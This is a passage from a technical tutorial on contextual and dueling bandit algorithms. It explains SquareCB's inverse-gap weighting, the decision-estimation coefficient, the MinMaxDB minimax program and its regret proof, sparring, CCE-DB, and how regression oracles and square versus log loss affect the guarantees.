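A larger $\gamma$ reduces the cost of exploration but makes prediction errors more expensive. The two terms are equal at $\gamma=2\sqrt{KT/\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)}$, which gives $2\sqrt{KT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)}$. The full theorem uses a slightly different $\gamma$ and states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, regret is at most

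$$4\sqrt{KT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)}+8\sqrt{KT\log(2/\delta)} .$$

With ten actions, a million rounds and an oracle regret of 13.8 (the natural logarithm of the number of functions, here a million), the simplified calculation sets $\gamma$ to about 1,700 and bounds the regret by about 23,500, or 0.024 per round. An action with a predicted gap of 0.1 then gets a probability of about 0.006. The full theorem has larger constants and, with $\delta=0.01$, gives a weaker bound of about 105,000, or 0.1 per round. Both are worst-case bounds, so they don't predict the algorithm's regret on a typical problem.

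Choosing $\gamma$ requires knowing the number of rounds and a bound on the oracle's regret in advance. The method also needs an online oracle. Foster and Rakhlin left open whether an offline oracle could replace it. In FALCON, a later algorithm, it can when contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

### Comparison with other ways of exploring

The simplest alternative is $\varepsilon$-greedy, which plays the action with the highest prediction except for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds, when it picks an action uniformly at random. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show that with the same kind of oracle its regret is of order

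$$K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)^{1/3}.$$

In the example above, that comes to about 52,000, against 12,000 for $\sqrt{KT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)}$, ignoring constants in both. The weakness of $\varepsilon$-greedy is that it tries every action at least a fraction $\varepsilon/K$ of the time, even clearly bad ones. Inverse-gap weighting tries those less often.

A more sophisticated alternative is the upper confidence bound (UCB) method. It tracks all the functions in $F$ that fit the past data reasonably well, and plays the action with the highest reward that any of them predicts. This works well for linear models, but Foster and Rakhlin point out that for general classes the regret can grow in proportion to the number of functions in $F$, whereas SquareCB's grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

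UCB has an advantage, though, when the best action beats every other action by a fixed margin in every context, because its regret then grows only logarithmically with $T$. Foster and Rakhlin prove that, for general classes, no method can achieve this while depending only on $\log|F|$. For every $T$, they construct a problem with two actions, no noise in the rewards, a margin of 1/4 and a class of at most $\sqrt{2T}$ functions, on which any given algorithm can have expected regret of at least $\sqrt T/16$. So SquareCB's failure to exploit a margin is partly due to a limit that applies to every algorithm.

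Any reduction that works for every oracle must have a factor of $\sqrt K$ in its regret bound, up to logarithmic factors. With no context and $K$ unrelated actions, an oracle can keep its regret down to $\log K$, but the best possible bandit regret is still of order $\sqrt{KT}$. The factor can be larger than necessary for particular classes. With linear rewards, for example, the regret of UCB-style methods depends on $K$ only through $\log K$.

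SquareCB is also used in practice, which is unusual for an algorithm with an optimal worst-case guarantee. Foster and Rakhlin's monograph reports that it is part of Vowpal Wabbit, the library behind Microsoft's Azure Personalizer service, and of Meta's Pearl library. The monograph also lists documented uses of SquareCB or its weighting rule at Uber, Adyen and Expedia.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

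The proof of SquareCB's bound needs only one property of the sampling rule, which is that regret minus a multiple of squared error is small whatever the truth. This suggests looking for the distribution that makes the worst case of that difference as small as possible. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, call the resulting minimum the decision-estimation coefficient. Their definition measures estimation error by the Hellinger distance, a distance between probability distributions, so that it covers everything the learner observes. The version for square loss is

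$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(F,\hat y)=\min_{p}\,\max_{f\in F}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\Bigl[f(a_f)-f(a)-\gamma\bigl(f(a)-\hat y(a)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $a_f$ is the best action under $f$. The formula describes a game. The learner picks a distribution $p$, and an opponent who knows $p$ picks the true reward function. The opponent wants the learner to have high regret, but pays a penalty for departing from the predictions on actions that the learner is likely to play. With contexts, the learner solves a new game in each round, using the functions of $a$ that $F$ allows in that context.

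SquareCB's inequality bounds this coefficient. Its squared-error term has the factor $\gamma/4$, so moving that term to the left-hand side gives $\mathrm{dec}_{\gamma/4}(F,\hat y)\le 2K/\gamma$ for any predictions $\hat y$ and any class $F$.

In fact, inverse-gap weighting is the exact solution of the game when the opponent can choose any $K$ real numbers as the true rewards. Suppose that the learner has picked $p$ and the opponent wants $a^\star$ to be the best action. Calculus gives the opponent's best choice, which sets every other reward $2/\gamma$ below its prediction and raises the reward of $a^\star$ by an amount that is larger the less often the learner plays it. The value of the game is then

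$$\hat y(a^\star)-\sum_a p(a)\hat y(a)+\frac1\gamma\left(\frac{1}{p(a^\star)}-1\right).$$

The opponent picks the $a^\star$ that makes this largest. If $a^\star$ were instead a random draw from $p$, the first two terms would cancel on average and the last would average $(K-1)/\gamma$. A maximum is at least as large as an average, so no distribution $p$ can bring the value below $(K-1)/\gamma$. To reach that level, the learner has to make the expression the same for every $a^\star$. This requires $\hat y(a)+1/(\gamma p(a))$ to be constant, or equivalently

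$$p(a)=\frac{1}{\lambda+\gamma\,\bigl(\hat y(b)-\hat y(a)\bigr)}$$

for every action, with the number $\lambda$ set so that the probabilities add up to 1.

SquareCB's rule replaces $\lambda$ with $K$ and gives $b$ the remaining probability, so the learner doesn't have to solve for $\lambda$. In the three-action example, the exact solution has $\lambda\approx1.25$ and probabilities of 0.80, 0.11 and 0.09, close to SquareCB's 0.83, 0.09 and 0.08. SquareCB's guarantee is looser, at $2K/\gamma$ instead of $(K-1)/\gamma$, which is about twice as large when there are many actions.

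The same argument works for other decision problems. A learner that solves the game in every round, using its current predictions, has regret at most $T$ times the largest value of the game plus $\gamma$ times the total estimation error. Foster and colleagues call this method Estimation-to-Decisions. Extending it to duels requires finding a distribution over pairs of actions that satisfies a similar inequality.

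The coefficient also gives a proven lower bound on the regret of every algorithm, including those that don't use regression. For $K$ unrelated actions, this bound is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, which is the right rate. If the reward is the output of a single ReLU neuron with $d$ inputs, the bound grows as $2^d$, so no exploration rule can make that problem easy in general. The upper and lower bounds don't match exactly, because only the upper bound includes estimation error. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) lists this as one of the gaps in the theory but does not try to close it.

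When the actions are related, solving the game for the specific class $F$ can be far better than inverse-gap weighting, which uses only the predictions. Foster and Rakhlin's "cheating code" example has 1,024 ordinary actions and ten special ones. Each special action has an average reward of either 0 or −1, and the ten values encode in binary the number of the best ordinary action. A learner that uses this structure can try each special action a few times, decode the number and play the best action from then on. UCB never tries the special actions, because their rewards are known to be at most zero, so it has to search through all 1,024 ordinary actions.

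## Turning pairwise predictions into a pair of actions

SquareCB turns a list of predicted rewards into a single action, but a dueling learner has to turn a matrix $\hat Y$ of predicted margins into two actions. The two obvious ways to reuse SquareCB unchanged both fail, and the failures help explain the design of MinMaxDB, Saha and Krishnamurthy's algorithm.

### Treating each pair as one action

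One shortcut is to treat each ordered pair $(a,b)$ as a single action, with a win for $a$ as its reward. SquareCB would then search for the most lopsided duel, which is the pair with the largest entry in the preference matrix.

In the earlier example, action 1 beats action 2 by a margin of 0.06 and action 5 by 0.20, while action 2 beats action 5 by 0.22. A learner choosing among these three actions would settle on playing action 2 against action 5, which has regret 0.13 in every round. Playing action 1 twice has no regret, but its average reward under this scheme is 0, so the learner gets more reward by matching a strong action against a weak one.

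Rewarding close duels instead wouldn't help, since two equally bad actions also tie. A duel's outcome doesn't measure how good the pair is. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, describe the reward and the feedback as decoupled. In their model, each action has a hidden utility for the user. The learner's score is the average utility of the two actions, but the learner observes only which one the user picked, which depends on the difference between their utilities.

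### Playing two copies against each other

A better approach, which Ailon and colleagues call Sparring, is to run two copies of a bandit algorithm, one for each slot. The left copy picks $a_t$, the right copy picks $b_t$, and the copy whose action wins receives a reward of 1 while the other receives 0. This pushes each copy toward strong actions, because its opponent is also learning to choose them.

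A short calculation shows why this can work. Fix any benchmark action $a^\star$ and measure rewards as margins. By playing $a_t$ instead of $a^\star$, the left copy gives up $P[a^\star,b_t]-P[a_t,b_t]$. The right copy gives up $P[a^\star,a_t]-P[b_t,a_t]$. Since $P[a_t,b_t]$ and $P[b_t,a_t]$ cancel, the total is

$$P[a^\star,a_t]+P[a^\star,b_t],$$

which is twice the dueling regret for the round. If both copies have low regret against $a^\star$, then so does the pair.

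However, each copy's rewards depend on what the other is doing. Ailon and colleagues couldn't prove a regret bound for Sparring when the copies are algorithms designed for fixed reward distributions, and they worried that both might get stuck in a poor state. But Sparring had the lowest regret in all 16 scenarios they simulated. They compared five algorithms on six actions, averaging 400 runs of up to 32,000 rounds.

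The difficulty goes away if the copies are adversarial bandit algorithms, because their guarantees hold for any sequence of rewards. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) uses the reduction to extend many results for ordinary bandits to duels, and credits Gupta and Saha with an earlier regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ for preference matrices that change arbitrarily. With contexts, Dudík and colleagues run two copies of Exp4.P against each other. After $m$ rounds, the copies' average weights form an approximate von Neumann winner over policies, with an error of order $\sqrt{K\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/m}$. This is the same 2015 algorithm described earlier, and it is slow because Exp4.P keeps a weight for every policy.

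The natural fix is to spar two copies of SquareCB, which needs no list of policies. This is where realizability breaks. The left copy's oracle would try to predict the reward of each action from the context, and the average margin for action $a$ in round $t$ is

$$\sum_b f^\star(x_t)[a,b]\,p^{\text{right}}_t(b).$$

An action's average reward changes whenever the right copy changes its distribution. In rock, paper, scissors, paper has a high average reward while the right copy mostly plays rock, and a low one after it switches to scissors. No single function of context and action fits the average rewards in both periods.

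The method still fails when preferences come from hidden rewards. Suppose the margin equals the difference in reward. An action with reward 0.9 has an average margin of 0.5 against an opponent whose actions average 0.4, but a margin of 0 once the opponent's average rises to 0.9. The actions keep the same ranking, but their average margins change, so the oracle can have a small excess loss over the best fixed function and still predict inaccurately.

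Ailon and colleagues also propose Doubler, an algorithm that divides time into stretches of doubling length. Within each stretch, it draws the left action from a fixed distribution, based on what the right side played in the previous stretch, so the right side faces an ordinary bandit problem. If the right side's regret grows as a power of $T$, Doubler's regret is larger by only a constant factor. However, the proof assumes hidden utilities and a linear link function, and with circular preferences the method would cycle. If the left side plays rock, the right side learns to play paper. In the next stretch, the left side plays paper and the right side learns to play scissors. Once the right side has learned its answer, the two sides are playing different actions, and an opponent who knows the pair can beat it by 1/2 on average.

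The table of pairwise preferences $f^\star(x)$ stays fixed under all of these schemes. MinMaxDB therefore uses the oracle to learn the table, then computes how to choose actions directly from it.

### The algorithm

In each round, Saha and Krishnamurthy's MinMaxDB does the following:

1. It observes the context $x_t$.
2. It asks the oracle for a prediction for every pair $a<b$, and fills in the matrix $\hat Y$. The entries below the diagonal are the same predictions with the sign flipped, and the diagonal is zero.
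3. It finds a distribution $p$ over the $K$ actions such that, for every action $i$,
$$\sum_b \hat Y[i,b]\,p[b]+\frac{2}{\gamma\,p[i]}\;\le\;\frac{5K}{\gamma}.$$
4. It draws $a_t$ and $b_t$ independently from $p$ and observes the verdict $o_t$.
5. It gives the oracle the context and the pair as a new example, with $o_t$ as the label.

Step 3 replaces inverse-gap weighting. The sum, denoted $m_i$, is the predicted margin by which action $i$ would beat a random draw from $p$. The other term on the left is large when the learner rarely plays $i$, so it allows for errors in the predictions about that action.

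The constraint has two consequences. First, no action can have a predicted margin as large as $5K/\gamma$ over the learner, so $p$ is approximately a von Neumann winner of the predicted matrix, and the approximation improves as $\gamma$ grows. Second, rearranging gives a minimum probability for each action:

$$p[i]\;\ge\;\frac{2}{5K-\gamma\,m_i}.$$

When the learner's mixture beats an action, $m_i$ is negative and the minimum is small but never zero. So the learner keeps testing actions that look bad, but less often the worse they look.

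The allowance comes from a game like the one behind the decision-estimation coefficient. An opponent chooses the true matrix and an action $i$ to play against the learner, and a penalty of $\gamma/4$ times the expected squared error of $\hat Y$ on the dueling pair is subtracted from the opponent's gain. If we ignore the constraints on preference matrices, the opponent does best by setting every entry in row $i$ to $2/(\gamma p[i])$ above its prediction. The penalty cancels half of this increase, leaving a gain of $1/(\gamma p[i])$. The allowance in the program is twice what the game requires, which worsens the bound by at most a constant factor.

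Step 3 generally has no simple formula because the margins $m_i$ depend on $p$, which the learner is trying to find. In SquareCB, by contrast, the learner can compute each action's gap directly from the predictions. Each constraint is still convex in $p$, since it adds a linear function to a multiple of $1/p[i]$, so standard solvers can solve the problem in time polynomial in $K$. Saha and Krishnamurthy note that a numerical error of order $K/\gamma$ changes the regret only by a constant factor. The number of predictions per round is also manageable for ten actions, which require 45, but 1,000 actions would require 499,500.

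### Why such a distribution always exists

It isn't obvious that any $p$ satisfies all $K$ constraints at once, because raising one action's probability lowers another's and changes all the margins. The proof treats the program as a game. For distributions $p$ and $q$, define

$$\Phi(p,q)=\sum_{a,b}q[a]\,\hat Y[a,b]\,p[b]+\frac2\gamma\sum_a\frac{q[a]}{p[a]}.$$

If $q$ puts all its weight on action $i$, $\Phi$ equals the left side of constraint $i$. So a suitable $p$ exists if the learner can keep $\Phi$ at or below $5K/\gamma$ against every $q$.

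As stated, the learner has to choose $p$ first. The minimax theorem allows us to reverse the order because $\Phi$ is linear in $q$ and convex in $p$. The one technical obstacle is that $\Phi$ is infinite when some $p[a]$ is zero. To avoid this, the learner mixes in a little uniform play, replacing $p[a]$ with $(1-\varepsilon)p[a]+\varepsilon/K$.

Now $q$ comes first, and the learner can copy it by setting $p=q$. This is the same trick that showed every preference matrix has a von Neumann winner. A distribution ties with itself, so the first sum in $\Phi$ would be zero without the uniform play, and with it the sum is at most $\varepsilon$. In the second sum, each term is

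$$\frac{q[a]}{(1-\varepsilon)q[a]+\varepsilon/K}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\;\le\;2$$

as long as $\varepsilon\le1/2$. The $K$ terms together contribute at most $4K/\gamma$. Choosing $\varepsilon=K/\gamma$, which is at most $1/2$ if $\gamma\ge2K$, gives a total of $5K/\gamma$.

The constant 5 is an artefact of fixing $\varepsilon$. Letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero in the same argument brings the total down to $2K/\gamma$, with no condition on $\gamma$. It can't go lower. If we average the left sides of the $K$ constraints with weights $p[i]$, the margins cancel, because $p$ ties with itself, and the allowances add up to exactly $2K/\gamma$. The largest left side is at least the average. When it equals the average, every left side must be the same:

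$$m_i+\frac{2}{\gamma\,p[i]}=\frac{2K}{\gamma}\quad\text{for every } i,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p[i]=\frac{2}{2K-\gamma\,m_i}.$$

Exactly one distribution has this property, so it is a natural choice among the many that satisfy the looser program.

### The connection with inverse-gap weighting

That last formula resembles SquareCB's. When the predictions come from a single scale of merit, the two rules are the same except for the value of $\gamma$. Saha and Krishnamurthy describe MinMaxDB as an adaptation of SquareCB but don't give this short calculation.

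Suppose that $\hat Y[i,b]=r_i-r_b$ for some numbers $r_1,\dots,r_K$. Let $\bar r$ be the average of these numbers under $p$, so that $m_i=r_i-\bar r$, and let $\text{gap}_i$ be the distance from $r_i$ to the highest value $r_{\max}$. Now try

$$p[i]=\frac{2}{m+\gamma\,\text{gap}_i},$$

with the number $m$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The allowance for action $i$ is then $m/\gamma+\text{gap}_i$, and the left side of its constraint is

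$$r_i-\bar r+\frac m\gamma+\text{gap}_i\;=\;r_{\max}-\bar r+\frac m\gamma .$$

This is the same for every action, so by the averaging argument it equals $2K/\gamma$, and $p$ satisfies the program. Dividing the formula's numerator and denominator by 2 gives the exact single-action solution from the previous section, with $\gamma$ replaced by $\gamma/2$.

For the earlier example, with rewards 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 and $\gamma=20$, the solution has $m\approx3.01$ and probabilities of about 0.66, 0.18 and 0.15. The exact single-action rule gave 0.80, 0.11 and 0.09, so the dueling learner explores more at the same $\gamma$.

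It doesn't learn from all of that exploration. Because the learner draws its two actions independently, they are the same action with probability

$$0.66^2+0.18^2+0.15^2\approx0.50.$$

In this example, about half of all duels compare an action with itself, so their outcomes provide no information. With $\gamma=200$, the proportion rises to 91%. Some of these duels are unavoidable, because playing the best action twice is the only way to have zero regret here. But if a person has to judge every duel, much of that work is wasted. Sekhari and colleagues' AURORA algorithm uses the same program as MinMaxDB but requests a label only when it needs one.

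The example also shows how loose the published program can be. With three actions and $\gamma=20$, the right-hand side $5K/\gamma$ is 0.75. For the uniform distribution, the left-hand sides are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, all below this bound, so it is a valid solution even though it does not depend on the predictions. Two implementations of MinMaxDB could therefore behave quite differently while having the same guarantee.

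#### A circular example

If preferences run in a circle, no list of rewards can reproduce $\hat Y$, and the gap formula doesn't apply. The program still does. In ordinary rock, paper, scissors the exact solution is uniform for every $\gamma$, by symmetry. A lopsided circle is more informative. Suppose that $A$ beats $B$ by a margin of 0.8 (90% of duels), while $B$ beats $C$ and $C$ beats $A$ by only 0.4 (70% of duels):

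| | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| $B$ | −0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| $C$ | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Here are the exact solutions for several values of $\gamma$. The last column is the strongest opponent's margin if the predictions are right:

| $\gamma$ | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | Predicted regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
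| 200 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

The limit is the von Neumann winner. Action $C$ wins only one matchup, and by a modest margin, but it gets half the weight because it is the only action that beats $A$. Without $C$, an opponent could play $A$ to exploit the learner's use of $B$. A rule that ranked actions by their average margin would put $A$ first and $C$ second, and would concentrate on $A$ as $\gamma$ grew. An opponent could then play $C$ and win 70% of duels.

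### From prediction error to regret

The examples so far have assumed that the predictions are correct, but the guarantee must also hold when they are wrong. As with SquareCB, it rests on a single-round inequality that makes no assumption about the true matrix. Foster and Rakhlin had hoped that this round-by-round style of argument would be useful beyond their own problem, and MinMaxDB is one such use.

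Fix a round, drop the context from the notation, and let $d[i,b]=f^\star[i,b]-\hat Y[i,b]$ be the error for one pair. Both of the learner's actions come from $p$, so the true margin of an opponent who plays $i$ is

$$\sum_b f^\star[i,b]\,p[b]=\sum_b\hat Y[i,b]\,p[b]+\sum_b d[i,b]\,p[b].$$

The first sum is the predicted margin. The program bounds it by $5K/\gamma-2/(\gamma p[i])$.

The second sum is the average error in row $i$. Call it $e$. The SquareCB proof used the fact that $z\le cz^2+\frac1{4c}$, and taking $c=\gamma p[i]/4$ here gives

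$$e\;\le\;\frac\gamma4\,p[i]\,e^2+\frac{1}{\gamma\,p[i]}.$$

The last term would be a problem for an action that the learner rarely plays, but the $-2/(\gamma p[i])$ from the program more than cancels it. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so $e^2\le\sum_b p[b]\,d[i,b]^2$, and what remains is

$$\sum_b f^\star[i,b]\,p[b]\;\le\;\frac{5K}\gamma+\frac\gamma4\sum_b p[i]\,p[b]\,d[i,b]^2\;\le\;\frac{5K}\gamma+\frac\gamma4\sum_{a,b}p[a]\,p[b]\,d[a,b]^2 .$$

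This holds for every $i$, including the strongest opponent. The final sum is the expected squared error on the dueling pair, which the oracle's guarantee covers.

The proof relies on the two actions being drawn independently. The pair $(i,b)$ then has probability $p[i]\,p[b]$, so the learner tests action $i$ against the same mixture of opponents that its regret depends on. If the learner always played its favourite action in one slot, it could learn how $i$ compares with the favourite but not with the rest of the mixture.

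### The theorem

Adding up the rounds gives

$$\text{BR-Regret}_T\;\le\;\frac{5KT}{\gamma}+\frac\gamma4\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T).$$

The two terms are equal when $\gamma=\sqrt{20KT/\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)}$. With that choice, Saha and Krishnamurthy's theorem states that

$$\text{BR-Regret}_T\;\le\;\sqrt{5KT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)}\qquad\text{for } T\ge4K\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T).$$

The paper's own short proof splits the terms less tightly and gives $\sqrt{10}$ instead of $\sqrt5$, while its main proof, which uses the minimax game, gives the constant in the theorem. The condition on $T$ ensures that $\gamma\ge2K$. The regret bound holds even when the condition fails, because the bound is then larger than $T$ and regret is at most 1 per round.

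This bound holds on average over the random verdicts and the learner's random draws. As with SquareCB, a high-probability version needs slightly larger constants and a term in $\log(1/\delta)$.

No step of the argument links one round to another, so the true matrix can come from different functions in different rounds. Saha and Krishnamurthy point out that the same regret bound applies if preferences drift slowly and the oracle can track them with a small total squared error.

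#### A worked budget

Take ten actions, a million rounds and a class of a million functions. For a finite class, some oracles guarantee $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)\le2\ln|F|$, which is about 27.6 here. This is double the figure used in the SquareCB example, partly because verdicts range over $[-1,1]$ instead of $[0,1]$. The theorem sets $\gamma$ to about 2,700 and bounds the regret by

$$\sqrt{5\cdot10\cdot10^6\cdot27.6}\approx37{,}000,$$

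or 0.037 per round. In other words, the strongest opponent in each round would win at most about 51.9% of its duels against the learner, averaged over the run.

The guarantee is much weaker for short runs. After 10,000 rounds the regret bound is about 3,700, or 0.37 per round, so the opponent could still win 69% of the time. Below about 1,400 rounds the bound guarantees nothing.

These figures depend heavily on the slack in the proof, so the way the bound scales is more informative than its exact value. If the learner uses the exact solution, with $2K/\gamma$ on the right-hand side, and the proof sets $c=\gamma p[i]/8$, the allowances cancel exactly and the regret is at most $2KT/\gamma+\gamma\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)/8$. With the best $\gamma$, this bound is $\sqrt{KT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)}$, or about 16,600 in the example.

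### Where the guarantee is weak

MinMaxDB's rate for finite classes is optimal in terms of $|F|$, but that doesn't mean that the algorithm is the best choice for every problem. The clearest exception is the problem with no context, where there is just one unknown matrix. An oracle for this problem has to learn about $K^2/2$ unrelated entries. Saha and Krishnamurthy construct a class with $\log|F|$ of order $K^2$, up to logarithmic factors, and the regret bound becomes

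$$\sqrt{K\cdot T\cdot K^2}=\sqrt{K^3T}.$$

This is $K$ times the optimal rate of $\sqrt{KT}$. With ten actions and a million rounds, the two rates are about 32,000 and 3,200, ignoring logarithms and constants.

The optimal rate is the same for duels as for rewards. Sparring two adversarial algorithms achieves the rate for rewards, with each copy tracking only how well its own $K$ actions are doing and never estimating the matrix. The rate can't be lower because, as Ailon and colleagues observe, a dueling algorithm can be used to solve an ordinary bandit problem with at most twice the regret, so the lower bound for rewards also holds for duels.

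Saha and Krishnamurthy also claim the $\sqrt{KT}$ rate for best-response regret, citing earlier work on sparring, but the calculation for two copies proves it only against a fixed benchmark. Two copies whose strategies cycle around a von Neumann winner can do well against every fixed action and still be easy to beat in each round, so part of the gap may arise because best-response regret is a stricter measure.

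Like SquareCB, MinMaxDB also requires $T$ and a bound on $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)$ in advance, though rough values are good enough. If the learner's guess for $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)$ is four times too small, $\gamma$ is twice as large as it should be. One of the two terms in the regret bound then halves and the other doubles, which increases the bound by 25%. Setting $\gamma$ is harder when the oracle has no known regret bound, because the learner then has to choose it by trial and error.

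The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how MinMaxDB compares with Sparring in practice or whether the theorem's value of $\gamma$ is sensible. Parameters chosen by worst-case analysis often lead to more exploration than real problems need, and half of this algorithm's exploration can be wasted on duels between identical actions.

### An alternative based on confidence bounds

Saha and Krishnamurthy also describe CCE-DB, a dueling version of UCB that doesn't use a regression oracle. They adapt it from research on Markov games, in which several players compete over many steps.

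For a single unknown matrix, the learner keeps an estimate $\hat P[a,b]$ of each entry and a confidence width $C[a,b]$, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ duels between the two actions. It then forms an optimistic matrix $U=\hat P+C$. Adding the width raises the estimates for both actions in a pair, so $U[a,b]+U[b,a]=2C[a,b]$ instead of zero.

Because of this optimism, $U$ no longer describes a zero-sum game, and finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game can be computationally hard. CCE-DB instead uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a joint distribution over pairs of actions where neither side could do better on average by always playing one fixed action instead of the one drawn for it. Such an equilibrium always exists, and a linear program finds it.

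To bound the regret, suppose that an opponent plays any action against the learner's pair. Its true margins are at most the optimistic ones. The equilibrium condition then limits its margin against the left action to the average of $U[b,a]$ over the learner's pairs, and its margin against the right action to the average of $U[a,b]$. These two averages add up to twice the average confidence width, so

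$$\text{regret in one round}\;\le\;\sum_{a,b}p[a,b]\,C[a,b].$$

The learner therefore has high regret only when it plays pairs whose outcomes are still uncertain, and each such duel reduces that uncertainty. Total regret over $T$ rounds is of order $K\sqrt T\log(KT)$. Ignoring logarithms, this is better than MinMaxDB's $\sqrt{K^3T}$ by a factor of $\sqrt K$, but still above $\sqrt{KT}$.

The method extends to linear models, but it needs a valid confidence interval for every pair in every context, and the intervals must shrink as data accumulate. For a general function class they may not shrink, because two functions can agree on all past duels and disagree completely about the next one, which leaves the interval for that pair as wide as it was at the start. MinMaxDB needs only a bound on the total squared error over the pairs it plays, not a measure of uncertainty for each prediction.

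## Choosing the regression oracle, and the cost of near-certain preferences

MinMaxDB's regret bound is of order $\sqrt{KT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)}$, so the choice of oracle affects the guarantee only through $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)$. This term depends on the function class and the learning method. If preferences come from hidden rewards, it can also depend on how one-sided the duels are.

### Oracles for common function classes

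The table lists oracles from Saha and Krishnamurthy's appendix, with the dueling regret that MinMaxDB's theorem gives for each. The two regret columns omit constants. The last column is the bound per round for ten actions and a million rounds, assuming a million functions in the finite class and 20 features wherever $d$ appears.

| Function class | Oracle | $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)$ | Dueling regret | Per round |
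|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Exponential weights | $\log\lvert F\rvert$ | $\sqrt{KT\log\lvert F\rvert}$ | 0.037 |
| Linear, $d$ features | Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth | $d\log(T/d)$ | $\sqrt{dKT\log(T/d)}$ | 0.10 |
| Linear | Online gradient descent | $\sqrt T$ | $K^{1/2}T^{3/4}$ | 0.22 |
| Generalised linear | GLMtron | $\sqrt T$ | $K^{1/2}T^{3/4}$ | 0.22 |
| Generalised linear, $d$ features | Second-order GLMtron | $\kappa^2 d\log T$ | $\kappa\sqrt{dKT\log T}$ | 0.60 |
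| Kernel | Kernelised online gradient descent | $\sqrt T$ | $K^{1/2}T^{3/4}$ | 0.22 |

Exponential weights keeps a weight for every function in the class and predicts with the weighted average of their predictions. After each duel, it reduces the weights of the functions that predicted badly. Its regret is low, but its running time is proportional to $|F|$, which the term "oracle-efficient" doesn't take into account.

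The Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster is a form of ridge regression that takes the new input into account before predicting its label. Each update takes about $d^2$ operations. Online gradient descent takes about $d$ operations per update because it only takes a small step to reduce the loss on the latest duel.

A generalised linear class passes a linear score through a fixed link function, as the BTL model does when rewards are linear in some features. GLMtron learns such a class by adjusting its parameters in proportion to the error in the predicted probability. The second-order version has a bound that grows more slowly with $T$ but contains $\kappa$, the inverse of the link function's smallest slope. The table uses $\kappa\approx5$, the value for the sigmoid when reward gaps are at most 1. Kernel classes replace the list of features with a measure of similarity between inputs, which can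 represent infinitely many features.

The difference between a logarithmic oracle regret and one of order $\sqrt T$ is substantial. At a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000, compared with 27.6 for the finite class. With $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)=\sqrt T$, the theorem gives

$$\sqrt{5\cdot10\cdot10^6\cdot1000}\approx224{,}000,$$

or 0.22 per round. The strongest opponent could then win 61% of its duels against the learner, compared with 51.9% for the finite class. The bound per round also shrinks more slowly, as $T^{-1/4}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$, so it would take about 1.3 billion rounds to bring it down to 0.037.

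Even so, an oracle with regret of order $\sqrt T$ can be the better choice, because the bound for gradient descent does not depend on the number of features. At a million rounds, ignoring constants, the gradient descent bound is lower than the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth bound once there are more than about 110 features. With 4,096 features, a typical size for a language model's internal representations, the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth bound on dueling regret exceeds 1 per round and so guarantees nothing. Similarly, with 20 features and $\kappa\approx5$, the bound for second-order GLMtron beats plain GLMtron's only after about 90 million rounds.

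### Square loss and log loss

A learner can train on duels in two main ways. One is to treat the verdict, $+1$ or $-1$, as a number and predict it with square loss. The best prediction is then the average verdict, however the verdicts are generated, so this works even if preferences are cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

The other is to assume the BTL model, assign a reward to every action, and look for the reward function under which the observed winners were most likely. This amounts to minimising the log loss

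$$\sum_t\log\Bigl(1+\exp\bigl(-o_t\,[r(x_t,a_t)-r(x_t,b_t)]\bigr)\Bigr).$$

RLHF usually trains its reward models to predict one reward per action, and the difference between two rewards gives the predicted margin. With 1,000 actions, this takes 1,000 predictions instead of the 499,500 needed to predict every pair's margin directly, but it rules out circular preferences.

Sekhari and colleagues derive both losses from a convex function $\Phi$. They use its derivative as the link function and define the loss on a score $z$ as $\Phi(z)-z(o+1)/2$. A quadratic $\Phi$ gives the square loss, up to a constant factor, and $\Phi(z)=\log(1+e^z)$ gives the log loss. Their regret bound is of order $\sqrt{KT\beta}$, where $\beta$ contains the oracle's regret divided by $\alpha$ and a confidence term divided by $\alpha^2$. For the log loss, $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible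 scores. In their reward-based example, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the slope is at least 0.197 and these divisions increase the bound only modestly.

The slope enters their bound because they need accurate scores, and a score is the input to the link function. MinMaxDB needs only accurate margins, and for those log loss works without any condition on the slope. Suppose the true probability of a win is $q$ and the oracle predicts $\hat q$. The average excess log loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how hard they are to tell apart. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the squared error in the margin:

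$$4(q-\hat q)^2\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\hat q).$$

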